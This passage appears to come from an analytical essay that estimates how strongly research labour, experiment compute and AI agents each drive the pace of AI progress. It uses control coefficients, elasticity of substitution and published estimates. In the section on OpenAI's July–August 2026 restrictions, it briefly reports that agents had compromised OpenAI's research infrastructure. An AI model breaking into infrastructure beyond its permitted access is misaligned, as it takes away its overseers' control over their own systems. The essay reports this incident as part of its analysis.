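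A researcher with no spending limit also has little reason to economise, and may leave agents running on tasks worth far less than they cost. The agents' share of the budget would then overstate their control.

Agents' share of the work is much larger when measured in hours than in dollars. In mid-August, agents at OpenAI worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, so they supplied about three quarters of all working time. By cost, with the assumed salary and the lowest possible average, they made up about a fifth. Hours are the worse guide to control, since an agent can run all night on something that nobody would have paid a person to do. The amount of text that agents produce is also a poor guide to control. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of their output, but a short plan may determine what a hundred people do for the next month.

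OpenAI also tracks how researchers divide their time, and these time shares can be used to split the control of staff among their tasks. Suppose that staff have a control coefficient of 0.33 and spend a fifth of their time reviewing code. If reviewing becomes 1% faster, it frees 0.2% of their time, and research speeds up by 0.33 × 0.2%, or about 0.07%. This calculation works only if nobody is waiting for the reviewer. A director who spends one hour a week approving large experiments may hold up dozens of people, and the approvals then have far more control than this calculation would give them.

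### Exponents chosen by judgement

Some forecasters skip the budgets and estimate the coefficients directly. Ryan Greenblatt does this in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay prompted by Anthropic's claims about its Mythos model. Redwood Research is an AI safety organisation. Greenblatt's formula for the speed of research on algorithms, compared with its present speed, is

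$$\text{speed of research} = s^{0.55} \times c^{0.45}$$

The serial labour acceleration, *s*, is how many times faster all staff would have to work without AI to match the gain from AI assistance. The factor *c* is the increase in experiment compute. Each exponent in such a formula is a control coefficient. If staff work 1% faster, research goes 0.55% faster, and 1% more compute adds 0.45%.

The exponents add up to one because Greenblatt reasons much as Kacser and Burns did. If everybody worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times the compute for experiments, research would go *X* times as fast. (This ignores the distinction between more chips and faster ones, which Greenblatt thinks matters little in practice.) The split between staff and compute is a matter of judgement. Greenblatt finds 0.7 for staff and 0.3 for compute somewhat plausible, as well as the reverse, and expects the formula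 to hold roughly for increases of less than 30-fold.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) treats labour and experiment compute as similarly important, which amounts to exponents of about one half each. The estimates so far, assuming constant returns for Epoch AI's, are as follows.

| Estimate | Staff | Experiment compute |
|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research, main guess | 0.55 | 0.45 |
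| Redwood Research, more weight on staff | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Redwood Research, more weight on compute | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Cotra | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Epoch AI, from spending | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) | 0.67 (0.59 to 0.75) |

Greenblatt's 0.55 and Epoch AI's 0.33 could both be right, although they differ. Greenblatt's figure is for making staff faster. Epoch AI's comes from what companies pay for, and a company can hire more researchers much more easily than it can buy faster ones. Greenblatt considers increasing the number of staff much less useful than speeding them up by the same factor.

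If doubling the number of researchers helps as much as making the existing ones a third faster, then 1% more researchers is worth about 0.41% more speed, because 2 to the power of 0.41 is about 1.33. The coefficient for the number of researchers would then be 0.55 × 0.41, or about 0.23, which is half of compute's 0.45. A company in this position would spend a third of its research budget on staff and two thirds on compute, as Epoch AI guessed. Its budget would be a good guide to the value of hiring but not to the value of AI tools that make everybody faster.

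All of the estimates divide control between inputs, because the methods behind them can't produce any other result. A formula with two positive exponents always divides control between two inputs, and a company that pays for both staff and compute will have two positive spending shares, even if it follows a strict recipe. I would still give the estimates some weight, since the people who set the budgets and those who study the companies evidently believe that both inputs matter. But the estimates don't rule out compute as the single limit.

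Cotra's equal weights are also an assumption, used to work out how much faster Anthropic's staff must have become if its models are improving twice as fast as before. The calculation can be reversed to estimate the coefficient for labour. Cotra estimates that Anthropic's algorithms are improving two to three times as fast as they used to, and staff there informally report that AI makes them about 12 times as productive. If both figures are right, the coefficient is between 0.28 and 0.44, because 12 raised to those powers gives 2 and 3. Cotra keeps the equal weights and explains the gap by supposing that improvements have become harder to find, so sustaining the same pace now takes a larger speed-up of labour. The productivity figure is only a rough self-report, so nobody can tell whether the coefficient is lower or improvements have become harder to find.

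These coefficients are for research on algorithms. Capabilities also improve when companies train on more compute, and Greenblatt attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to larger training runs. Multiplying the exponents by two thirds gives coefficients for overall progress of about 0.37 for the speed of staff and 0.30 for experiment compute. The remaining 0.33 belongs to the growth rate of training compute, because a one-time increase would raise capabilities only once, while faster growth raises the pace of progress for as long as it lasts. On these figures, control is split almost equally among the three. With Greenblatt's alternative exponents, the coefficients would be 0.47 for staff and 0.20 for experiment compute, or the reverse.

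### OpenAI's accidental experiment

Restrictions that OpenAI had to place on its own research in July and August 2026 somewhat resembled an inhibitor experiment. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the container service that gave programs an isolated place to run during training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions. The compute going into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from feedback on tasks it attempts, fell sharply while teams adapted their work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

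The July shutdown shows very little about control, because shutting down any essential step stops the work that depends on it. Like phosphofructokinase in yeast, the container service was necessary, but a slightly better one might not have made training faster.

The August restriction is more informative because it applied to only one model. On 7 August, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, as its safety rules define them, and moved work on Astra into more secure research environments. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% and the number allocated to other models rose by 17.2%. OpenAI calculates that the rise offset about 85% of the fall.

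Given these percentages, the rise could cover 85% of the fall only if the other models started with almost three times as many chips as Astra. Of every 100 chips in these workloads before the restriction, about 25 worked on Astra and 75 on the other models. Afterwards, about 10 worked on Astra and 87 on the other models, so the total fell by only about 2%.

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes this as compute that moved rather than stopped. Similarly, when an experimenter inhibits one branch of a metabolic pathway with a fixed supply, material moves to the other branch if that branch can take more. OpenAI's other teams evidently could take more compute, since within a week those working on other models found a use for the chips that Astra had given up. OpenAI says researchers told it the same thing.

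This suggests that other teams had experiments waiting for chips, and that compute was limiting them to some degree. But teams will also run experiments of doubtful value when chips suddenly become available, so their willingness to take the chips doesn't show how much they gained.

For the same reason, the episode can't show what happened to progress. About 15 of every 100 chips left Astra, and about 13 of those moved to other models. If an hour of computing on another model was worth as much to OpenAI's research as an hour on Astra, the company lost about 2% of its useful computing in these workloads. If it was worth half as much, the loss was about 9%, and if it was worth nothing, 15%. The true loss was probably between 2% and 15%, since teams usually do their most valuable experiments first.

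August was also an unusual time to start measuring. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the chips running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra were testing OpenAI's new safety and security measures, so much of what the restriction displaced may have been testing that would not have led to better algorithms. Some of the increase for other models might have happened without the restriction. The figures also cover only one week of certain reinforcement learning workloads, while a useful idea may take months to reach a released model.

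To learn about control from such an interruption, OpenAI would have to track its results as well as its chips. It could compare teams that depended on Astra with teams that didn't, and count how many of each group's improvements went into later models. But if the other teams did better because they had received Astra's chips, the comparison would exaggerate the harm to the company as a whole.

OpenAI has evidence of a milder change at another step, technical support. Its agents are good at solving problems with internal research software, and fewer researchers now ask other teams for help. One support team has stopped holding its regular sessions. Over the same period, the number of experiments per active experimenter reached its highest level since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. This may mean that technical support had been holding back experiments. But other inputs seldom stay constant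 at a company growing this fast, and OpenAI's compute also grew a great deal, which could have produced the increase on its own.

### Random budgets for compute and staff

A company could solve this problem by changing its inputs on purpose. The Epoch AI researchers who estimated the compute share suggested giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Staff budgets could vary too. Suppose that a company divides its research teams at random into four groups for six months. One group carries on as before, another gets 20% more compute, another gets 20% more staff, and the last gets both. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

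| Change | Extra improvements found | Control coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20% more compute | 8% | 0.42 |
| 20% more staff | 6% | 0.32 |
| 20% more of both | 15% | 0.77 |

Each coefficient is a ratio of logarithms, such as ln 1.08 / ln 1.2 for compute. The last row measures λ, the response to more of everything, and also tests for a strict recipe. If neither extra compute nor extra staff had any effect alone but the two together raised output by 20%, the company would be in the same position as the biologists who boosted the tryptophan enzymes one at a time and gained almost nothing. Without the group that gets both, the company might conclude that neither input mattered.

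Research results are very uneven, which makes small effects hard to detect. A team may find nothing for a year and then something that changes the whole field. Suppose the standard deviation between teams is half the average output. If raising compute by 20% increased output by 8%, each group would need about 300 teams for the effect to be even twice its standard error, which is probably more than any AI company has. With the same coefficient, doubling compute would increase output by about 34%, and 18 teams in each group would be enough. But large changes alter the coefficients they are supposed to measure, as large doses of an inhibitor do, so the result would be hard to interpret.

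The groups would also affect one another. If a team with extra compute makes a discovery and shares it, the other teams improve too, and the experiment understates the value of compute. If the extra chips come from teams in the comparison group, the experiment overstates that value. Teams may also compete for a place in the next big training run, and a team with more chips might then win more often without the company making more progress.

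A short trial of this kind would understate the value of staff relative to compute. Researchers can use extra chips on the first day, but a new colleague may need months to learn the company's code and will take up other people's time while learning. Hiring could therefore slow research during a six-month trial, even if the new staff would be very valuable in their second year.

Companies could run the trial on small models to save money, but improvements that work on a small model sometimes fail on a large one. The Epoch AI researchers point out that testing ideas at the frontier takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which few organisations have.

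Coding agent use would be easier to vary than staff or chips. A company could raise or lower each team's spending limit from week to week and measure the effect on its research. Each limit would have to last long enough that people couldn't simply save up work for periods with a higher one. Because agent use is doubling every month, the way people work would also have changed by the time anyone analysed the results.

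### Asking people to imagine twice as much

A survey would be much cheaper. One could ask researchers how much faster their company's research would go with twice the staff, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Suppose someone answers 1.3, 1.4 and 1.9 times as fast. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers, 0.38, 0.49 and 0.93, are the average control coefficients over a doubling.

The answer about doubling both staff and compute is a check on the other two. If the exponents were constant, the effects would multiply, and doubling both would make research 1.3 × 1.4, or 1.82, times as fast, which is close to an answer of 1.9. Somebody who answers 1.05, 1.05 and 1.9 thinks research needs staff and compute in roughly fixed proportions, while an answer of 1.3, 1.4 and 1.5 means that they can largely substitute for each other. A survey that asked only about compute, or only about staff, would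 miss these differences.

The survey would need careful wording because "twice the staff" could mean adding strangers or adding people who already know the company's code and methods. Greenblatt specifies that in the comparison with a larger company, the new people have the same skills and knowledge as the present ones, including knowledge about the company. A respondent who imagines ordinary hiring would give a much lower figure. Asking instead about the same people working twice as fast would probably produce a higher one. The survey should also specify whether compute doubles for final training runs too or only for experiments.

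Respondents notice some obstacles more easily than others. A researcher whose experiment is waiting in a queue knows that compute is short, but may never find out that a colleague with better judgement would have chosen a different experiment. Surveys could therefore overstate compute's share of control and understate that of judgement. Respondents may also answer for their own team, where a hundred extra chips would make a great difference, rather than for the whole company, where they would make very little.

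Greenblatt would rather survey employees who understand the definitions and have thought hard about them than a representative sample. This should reduce confusion, but people who think a lot about AI forecasts may also share opinions about them. Greenblatt also suggests that an outside organisation run standardised surveys across companies. He complains that Anthropic published a fourfold productivity gain without explaining exactly what it had asked its staff.

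I would rely on the survey to learn whether researchers believe there is a single limit, and on a randomised trial to learn whether they are right. If most respondents said that extra staff would be useless without extra chips, a company could test that claim with a much smaller experiment.

### What companies could publish

Some of the missing information already exists in companies' accounts. Cunningham and colleagues list three things that AI companies could measure and share:

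- how fast the efficiency of their algorithms is improving
- how they divide research spending among people, data, experiment compute and inference for research
- how much AI models contribute to research, for example the share of technical advances they produce

The spending figures would help most in estimating control coefficients, because they would replace Epoch AI's guess and add the cost of agents. They would be more useful if companies separated experiments from final training and stated whether they valued inference at cost or at list price. Monthly figures would show how quickly the shares change, including most of the changes since August that a yearly average would hide.

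The share of advances that AI produces doesn't determine its control coefficient. Suppose agents find 60% of a company's improvements. 1% more agents would add very little if people would have found most of those improvements a week later anyway, but might add a great deal if people could never have found them.

Companies have reasons to keep such data private. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal data on staffing, training compute and model performance (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). Anthropic then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could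 publish its broad conclusions and list the kinds of important evidence it could not discuss.

Companies should find it easier to release percentages than the evidence behind them. A company can say that experiments take 55% of its research budget without revealing the size of the budget or what the experiments are. Rivals would still learn something about its strategy, but a rule for all companies would at least expose each of them equally. OpenAI already supports requiring companies to report publicly on their progress towards self-improving AI, and these reports could include spending shares. An outside evaluator with access to the accounts could check that every company counted the same things.

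## What happens to the other inputs when one becomes abundant?

Even exact control coefficients for every AI company would describe only the effects of small changes. Most forecasters want to know what happens when AI multiplies a company's research labour by 10 or 40 while its supply of chips hardly grows, and today's coefficients aren't enough to predict that.

Two companies with identical coefficients could respond very differently. In one, researchers with time to spare find ways to learn the same things from fewer or smaller experiments. In the other, every idea needs a test of a fixed size, so extra researchers only lengthen the queue for chips.

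### A formula for large changes

The difference between them is the elasticity of substitution (σ) between labour and compute. Economists often assume that σ stays the same however much the inputs change. This gives the constant elasticity of substitution, or CES, production function. Let *L* be research labour and *K* experiment compute, both in multiples of today's amounts. The pace of research *Y*, in multiples of today's pace, is then

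$$Y = \left(C L^{\rho} + (1-C) K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

where *C* is labour's control coefficient today. The exponent ρ is only σ in another form, negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. At exactly 1, the formula turns into the Cobb-Douglas form that Greenblatt uses, with the control coefficients as exponents.

If labour becomes *r* times as large and compute stays the same, the pace of research and labour's coefficient become

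$$\frac{J'}{J} = \left(C r^{\rho} + 1 - C\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad C' = \frac{C r^{\rho}}{C r^{\rho} + 1 - C}$$

The two coefficients still add up to one, so compute's new coefficient is 1 − *C*′.

When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula for the pace is the same as for the simple metabolic chain. The steps in a chain can replace each other in the limited sense that a minute saved at one shortens the total time as much as a minute saved at another, even though no step can do another's job.

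The table starts with labour's coefficient at 0.55, which is Greenblatt's main guess for staff speed. Each cell gives the new pace of research, with labour's new coefficient in brackets.

| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 1.38 (0.38) | 1.46 (0.55) | 1.51 (0.63) |
| 10 times | 1.98 (0.11) | 3.55 (0.55) | 4.79 (0.79) |
| 40 times | 2.16 (0.03) | 7.61 (0.55) | 15.43 (0.89) |
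| unlimited | 2.22 (0) | no ceiling (0.55) | no ceiling (1) |

Doubling labour speeds up research by 38% to 51% across the three cases, so a company that tried it could hardly tell which case it was in. With 40 times the labour, research in the fastest case is seven times as fast as in the slowest.

In a metabolic chain, speeding up one step always shifts control to the others. The summation theorem doesn't guarantee this, because it only requires the coefficients to add up to one. They do so in every column, but when the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2, the abundant input gains control. With 40 times the labour, compute's coefficient falls from 0.45 to 0.11 because researchers have found other ways to do most of what the chips did.

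When σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can't raise the pace beyond

$$\left(\frac{1}{1-C}\right)^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

With *C* at 0.55, this ceiling is 6.4 times today's pace if σ is 0.7, 2.2 times if σ is 0.5, and 1.4 times if σ is 0.3. At σ = 0 the ceiling equals today's pace, so extra labour adds nothing. This is a true single bottleneck, as in the strict recipe of one researcher to eight chips.

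Near that limit, control shifts suddenly. If σ is 0.1, hiring 50% more people cuts labour's coefficient from 0.55 to 0.03 and speeds up research by only 9%. A company whose inputs share control evenly today could therefore have a single bottleneck after one round of hiring.

### Weak links

Most estimates of σ for the wider economy are below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, cite a review of many studies in which the elasticity between capital and labour averages about 0.3, and newer studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They use 0.3 for the elasticity between the tasks that make up production. They call such tasks "weak links" because perfecting some of them can't make up for the ones that remain slow.

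Charles Jones (2026) gives computers as an example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. People have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because somebody still has to decide which calculations to do and which hypotheses to test.

Jones and Tonetti use the ceiling formula to calculate how strong this effect could be for software, which makes up about 2% of the American economy. If software tasks became infinitely productive and nothing else changed, output would rise by less than 1% at σ = 0.3 and by about 2% at σ = 0.5. If mental work worth a third of the economy became infinitely productive instead, output would rise by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, but would more than triple at σ = 0.75.

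Their most direct evidence is that the share of income going to the owners of computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. By the cost-share result from an earlier section, the control coefficient of computers therefore fell as they became abundant, as expected if σ is below 1.

Capital as a whole has kept its share of income, however, and Jones and Tonetti attribute this to automation. Rapid improvement in machines would have reduced their share, but businesses kept giving them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if nobody had automated more tasks after 1950, capital's share would have been almost zero by 2023 instead of 42%, and at least 87% of productivity growth in American business would have disappeared. The 87% assumes that σ is 0.3, and it drops to 57% if σ is 0.1. In either case, an input can stay important while it becomes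 abundant, as long as people keep finding new uses for it.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) makes a similar argument about research. Suppose that machines account for a third of a research budget, σ is 0.5, and the machines become infinitely good at their present tasks. With the same staff, research would go 1.5 times as fast. But the laboratory would also no longer need its machine budget, so it could hire 1.5 times as many people, and research would go 2.25 times as fast. An AI company with nearly free AI labour would spend the money it saved on chips. If suppliers had no more chips to sell, the company would get only the first of these gains.

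How many tasks AI can do matters more in this model than how well it does them. With σ at 0.5, infinitely capable AI that automated a quarter of researchers' present tasks could make research at most 4 times as fast. If it automated 90% of them, research could be at most 225 times as fast. To speed up research tenfold, AI would have to automate about half of the tasks, however well it did them.

Benjamin Jones takes the value of 0.5 from earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found it to be the median across hundreds of scientific and technical fields. But they estimated it from differences between the people on research teams, so it is better evidence of how well one researcher can make up for another than of whether researchers can make up for a shortage of chips.

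Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* raises the same concern about AI research. It warns that a model in which only mental labour improves AI would overstate the case for runaway progress, because experiments probably matter too and may keep needing about as much computing power. Tom Davidson quotes a more specific version of the argument in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Epoch AI argues that a σ of 0.7, one estimate for American manufacturing, would be low enough to stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight and calculates a ceiling of about 6 times today's speed.

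### Two answers from the same four companies

Manufacturing is a poor guide to AI research, so Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ for AI companies directly. Their paper, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, uses 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

Their method relies on changes in prices. When chips get cheaper relative to staff, a company that minimises its costs buys more compute per employee, and how much more depends on σ:

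$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

Here *K* is research compute, *H* is the number of employees, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee rises by σ percent. As compute gets cheaper, its share of the budget grows if σ is above 1 and shrinks if σ is below 1, as happened to computers in the wider economy.

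The estimated elasticity of substitution between labour and compute was 2.58. As chips got cheaper, the four companies spent a larger share of their money on them, which suggests that labour and compute replace each other easily. At that elasticity, research with 40 times today's labour and no more chips would be about 17 times as fast.

Whitfill and Wu also tested the possibility that researchers learn little from small experiments and have to run ones close in size to their company's biggest training runs. In that case the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

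$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

The factor *x* depends on how small an experiment can be and still be reliable. If a company has a third as much compute for research as for its main training run, it has enough for a third of a full-size experiment. If experiments a thousandth of that size are reliable enough, *x* is 1,000 and the company can run about 333.

If this hypothesis is right, buying more chips may not help research at all. A company that doubles both its research compute and the size of its training run can still run only 333 near-frontier experiments. Chips have some control over research only if the training run grows more slowly than the company's total compute.

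The estimate of σ was −0.10 with experiments in place of raw compute. The model doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean a single bottleneck.

The answers differ because chips became much cheaper relative to staff, while training runs grew so fast that a near-frontier experiment became more expensive. Meanwhile, the share of spending that went to staff fell. If the input is compute, companies spent more of their budget on it as it got cheaper, as buyers do when they can easily switch to something. If the input is experiments, its share of the budget grew even though it was getting more expensive, which happens when buyers can't manage without something.

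Whitfill and Wu repeated the estimates with different data and assumptions:

| Data | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but that is too generous for the raw-compute version. Its σ of 0.89 is below 1, and 40 times the labour would then make research about 6 times as fast, not 17. Forecasters can't use an estimate that changes this much with the method of pricing chips to judge whether labour could replace most of the compute.

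The estimate near zero has a different weakness. Whitfill and Wu applied one ratio of research to training compute to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that the estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. When they hold training compute constant, research compute is constant too, and only the number of employees can change. In effect, the estimate measures whether companies employed fewer people when people became more expensive relative to chips. The companies didn't, but a booming industry that hired as fast as it could would give the same result whatever its σ.

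The near-frontier hypothesis doesn't depend on this estimate, and there are other reasons to take it seriously. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a large part of measured efficiency gains may come from a few inventions that help more as training runs get bigger. A researcher who tested such an invention only on small models might see almost no benefit and drop it. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux in the debate about rapid self-improvement.

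### Could AI research escape the ceiling?

Davidson accepts that compute may eventually become a hard limit, but expects σ to be higher in AI research than in the economic studies. The values from those studies run from about 0.45 to 0.87, with ceilings between 2 and 100 times today's speed. Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

The economic estimates of σ come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, which typically varied by a factor of about two, while AI might multiply research labour by thousands. Nobody has tested whether σ stays constant over such a range. This is a good reason to distrust the ceilings, but it doesn't show that they are too low, since σ could also fall as the easy ways of saving compute run out.

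The history of AI research covers a wider range of compute per researcher. If researchers ten years ago each had a thousandth of today's compute, then starting from today's coefficients and a σ of 0.5, labour would have had a coefficient of about 0.001, and companies would have had almost no reason to compete for researchers. That is hard to believe, so σ for raw compute is probably higher than 0.5. But this argument doesn't count against the near-frontier hypothesis, because the number of near-frontier experiments per researcher has changed much less than compute has.

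Davidson also notes that economists find higher values of σ over longer periods, perhaps because people need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of inputs. Charles Jones proposed this explanation, though his later work on weak links supports the other side. In an ordinary industry the adjustment takes years or decades, but Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise research in days or weeks.

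To escape a shortage of chips, however, AI companies would have to use thought for tasks that chips do now. This would be an unusual way to reorganise, since businesses over the past century mostly learned to use machines for tasks that people had done. Davidson mentions an extreme case in which unlimited AI workers do an experiment's calculations in their heads, but concedes that it isn't practical. AI workers run on chips themselves, so they would use far more computing power than the experiment they were replacing.

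The economic studies also look at more workers, not at smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster AI progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median guess was 6 times. With a coefficient of 0.55 and a σ of 0.5, even unlimited labour could speed up progress by at most 2.2 times. Eight guesses are not much evidence, but they point to a real gap in the simple CES formula. It treats better researchers as if there were simply more of them, but better researchers also get more out of every chip, which raises the ceiling.

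Davidson's answer to the near-frontier hypothesis starts with more efficient algorithms. If they halve the compute needed to train a model of a given capability, a company can run twice as many experiments at that level. A defender of the hypothesis would reply that the frontier moves up as well, so near-frontier experiments stay as scarce as before. Davidson argues that these experiments have become much scarcer over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, and that algorithms kept improving at the usual rate. If progress depended on the number of near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed down.

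This is Davidson's strongest argument, though Epoch AI's point about scale weakens it. If many of the measured gains came from a few older inventions that helped more as models grew, efficiency could have kept rising even while companies discovered less. Ruling this out would require separating the effect of new discoveries from the growing benefit of old ones.

Davidson also thinks a maximum below 10 times today's speed seems implausibly low, and even 30 times seems somewhat low, given how much compute abundant labour could save. Participants in Forethought's 2024 interviews were more cautious, guessing that 900 times the mental labour would give a speed-up of 2 to 20 times. If labour's coefficient is 0.55, these guesses correspond to σ between about 0.47 and 0.89, almost the same range as in the economic studies.

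Companies may have several routes to better AI and need only one that uses little compute. They might learn from small experiments, write better software around existing models, or let models produce their own training data. We can't rule this out from present budgets, because companies choose their methods at present prices. A method that takes a thousand times the labour and a tenth of the chips makes no sense while labour is expensive, but it might if labour were almost free. Nobody has shown that any of these routes would keep working once the others had run out of compute.

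The disagreement over σ may not matter much in the early stages. With equal weights for labour and compute, 10 times the labour makes research 2.8 times as fast if σ = 0.83 and 3.2 times as fast if σ = 1. With 1,000 times the labour, research is 10 or 32 times as fast, and with 100,000 times the labour, 20 or 316 times. Davidson concludes that compute probably won't stop an acceleration early on but could do so later, and gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training compute within a year.

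### Can AI get more out of the same chips?

Several of these arguments depend on whether better-chosen experiments can make up for a shortage of compute. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured this directly by giving AI models and human experts eight open-ended AI research problems, such as choosing which documents to train a language model on. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100, a widely used AI chip.

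To separate good judgement from good programming, the study had the model or person under test decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while the same separate AI agent always wrote and ran the code. The human participants were 24 experts who had recently worked at places like OpenAI, Google DeepMind and NVIDIA. At least two of them attempted each problem, and the best human attempt was the standard for comparison.

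A model's compute multiplier is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a score, divided by the chip time the model needs to reach it. If the expert needs 40 hours and the model needs 20, the multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier of the best models had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

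In the CES formula, a multiplier of *m* works like *m* times as many chips, so it raises the ceiling by the same factor:

| Situation, with labour's coefficient at 0.55 | Chips used as well as today | Each chip does 2.3 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.5, 10 times the labour | 1.98 | 3.99 |
| σ = 0.5, unlimited labour | 2.22 | 5.11 |
| σ = 0, unlimited labour | 1 | 2.3 |

Even a company whose only bottleneck was compute would speed up by a factor of 2.3. These figures probably overstate the gain, because choosing good experiments is already part of what researchers do. The 0.55 therefore includes some of the value of choosing well, and the calculation counts that part twice. The figures also assume that a company's researchers choose experiments about as well as the experts in the study.

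The conditions were also easier than in real research. Each problem came with a quick and reliable score, so the models could always check whether they were making progress. For four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two older models, Opus 5.0 and Opus 4.5. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and Opus 4.5's from 0.14 to 0.06. With only four problems, the falls weren't statistically significant, and the comparison put the models at a disadvantage because the experts could see their scores. If hiding the score also halved Opus 5.5's multiplier, Opus 5.5 would be only slightly better than the experts, and the ceiling at σ = 0.5 would be about 2.6 instead of 5.1.

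The models' final scores improved more slowly than their speed at matching the experts' results. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled every 14.6 months, and this rate didn't change in December 2025. Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. None of the experts' submissions had one either. But the best human researchers were more careful about chance. They measured how much a score varied between identical runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1, one of the strongest models, rarely repeated an experiment.

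Extra thinking seemed to help. Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep working between experiments until it had produced 200,000 tokens (short pieces of text) or received the next result. It then used chip time 1.38 times as efficiently, though the confidence interval, from 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no improvement. The total cost of a run rose by 53%. At a company short of chips, the extra thinking would also take some chip time away from experiments.

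A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it, which is a practical version of Davidson's idea about doing experiments in one's head. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from descriptions and earlier results. They measured the gap between the error from guessing that the score would be the same as last time and the error that chance makes unavoidable. The best models had closed about half of this gap. If the trend continues, models will close 90% of it around October 2030.

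All of these experiments were small enough for one chip, so the study can't test the near-frontier hypothesis. A model might be excellent at finding improvements that work on a single H100 but fail in a large training run. A company with frontier-scale compute could check whether such improvements carry over by taking a random sample of those that AI agents discover on small models and testing each at several larger sizes. If most still worked, the company could rely on small experiments, and abundant AI labour would be much more valuable to it.

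## How much faster does AI progress go when one input is sped up?

By Anthropic's count, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged that May. Anthropic's models did not start improving eight times as fast, because code is only one input to research and research is only one source of better models.

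In July 2026, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, estimated how the eightfold increase might affect Anthropic's research. The first three rows of the table follow his calculation, though not all of his colleagues accept its assumptions. The last row adds Greenblatt's estimate that about two thirds of AI progress comes from algorithms.

| Quantity | Multiple of its level without AI | What the step assumes |
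|---|---|---|
| Code merged per engineer | 8 | Every line is worth as much as before |
| Output per researcher | 2.8 | Coding took half of researchers' time, and AI helps with nothing else |
| Speed of research on algorithms | 1.77 | Labour has a control coefficient of 0.55, and compute stays the same |
| Overall AI progress | 1.5 | Algorithms account for two thirds of progress |

The arithmetic is

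$$8^{0.5} = 2.83, \qquad 2.83^{0.55} = 1.77, \qquad \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1.77 + \tfrac{1}{3} = 1.51$$

In the first two steps, an exponent is the control coefficient, as in Greenblatt's formula for research speed. The last step is a sum because better algorithms and larger training runs each improve a model whether or not the other does, so slow growth in one can't hold back the other. Algorithms' share of the control over progress rises from 67% to 78%, whereas a step in a metabolic chain loses control when it speeds up.

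For a small change, multiplying the three coefficients gives a response coefficient of 0.5 × 0.55 × 0.67, or about 0.18. At the start, 1% more code makes AI progress about 0.18% faster.

Kwa guessed that coding takes half of researchers' time because that was roughly the median of what people found reasonable when asked. If it took 30%, overall progress would be 1.3 times as fast, and if it took 70%, 1.8 times as fast.

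### Why eight is a convenient number

The first step also assumes that code and other research work can replace each other to a moderate degree, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 1. Kwa found that other values hardly change the result.

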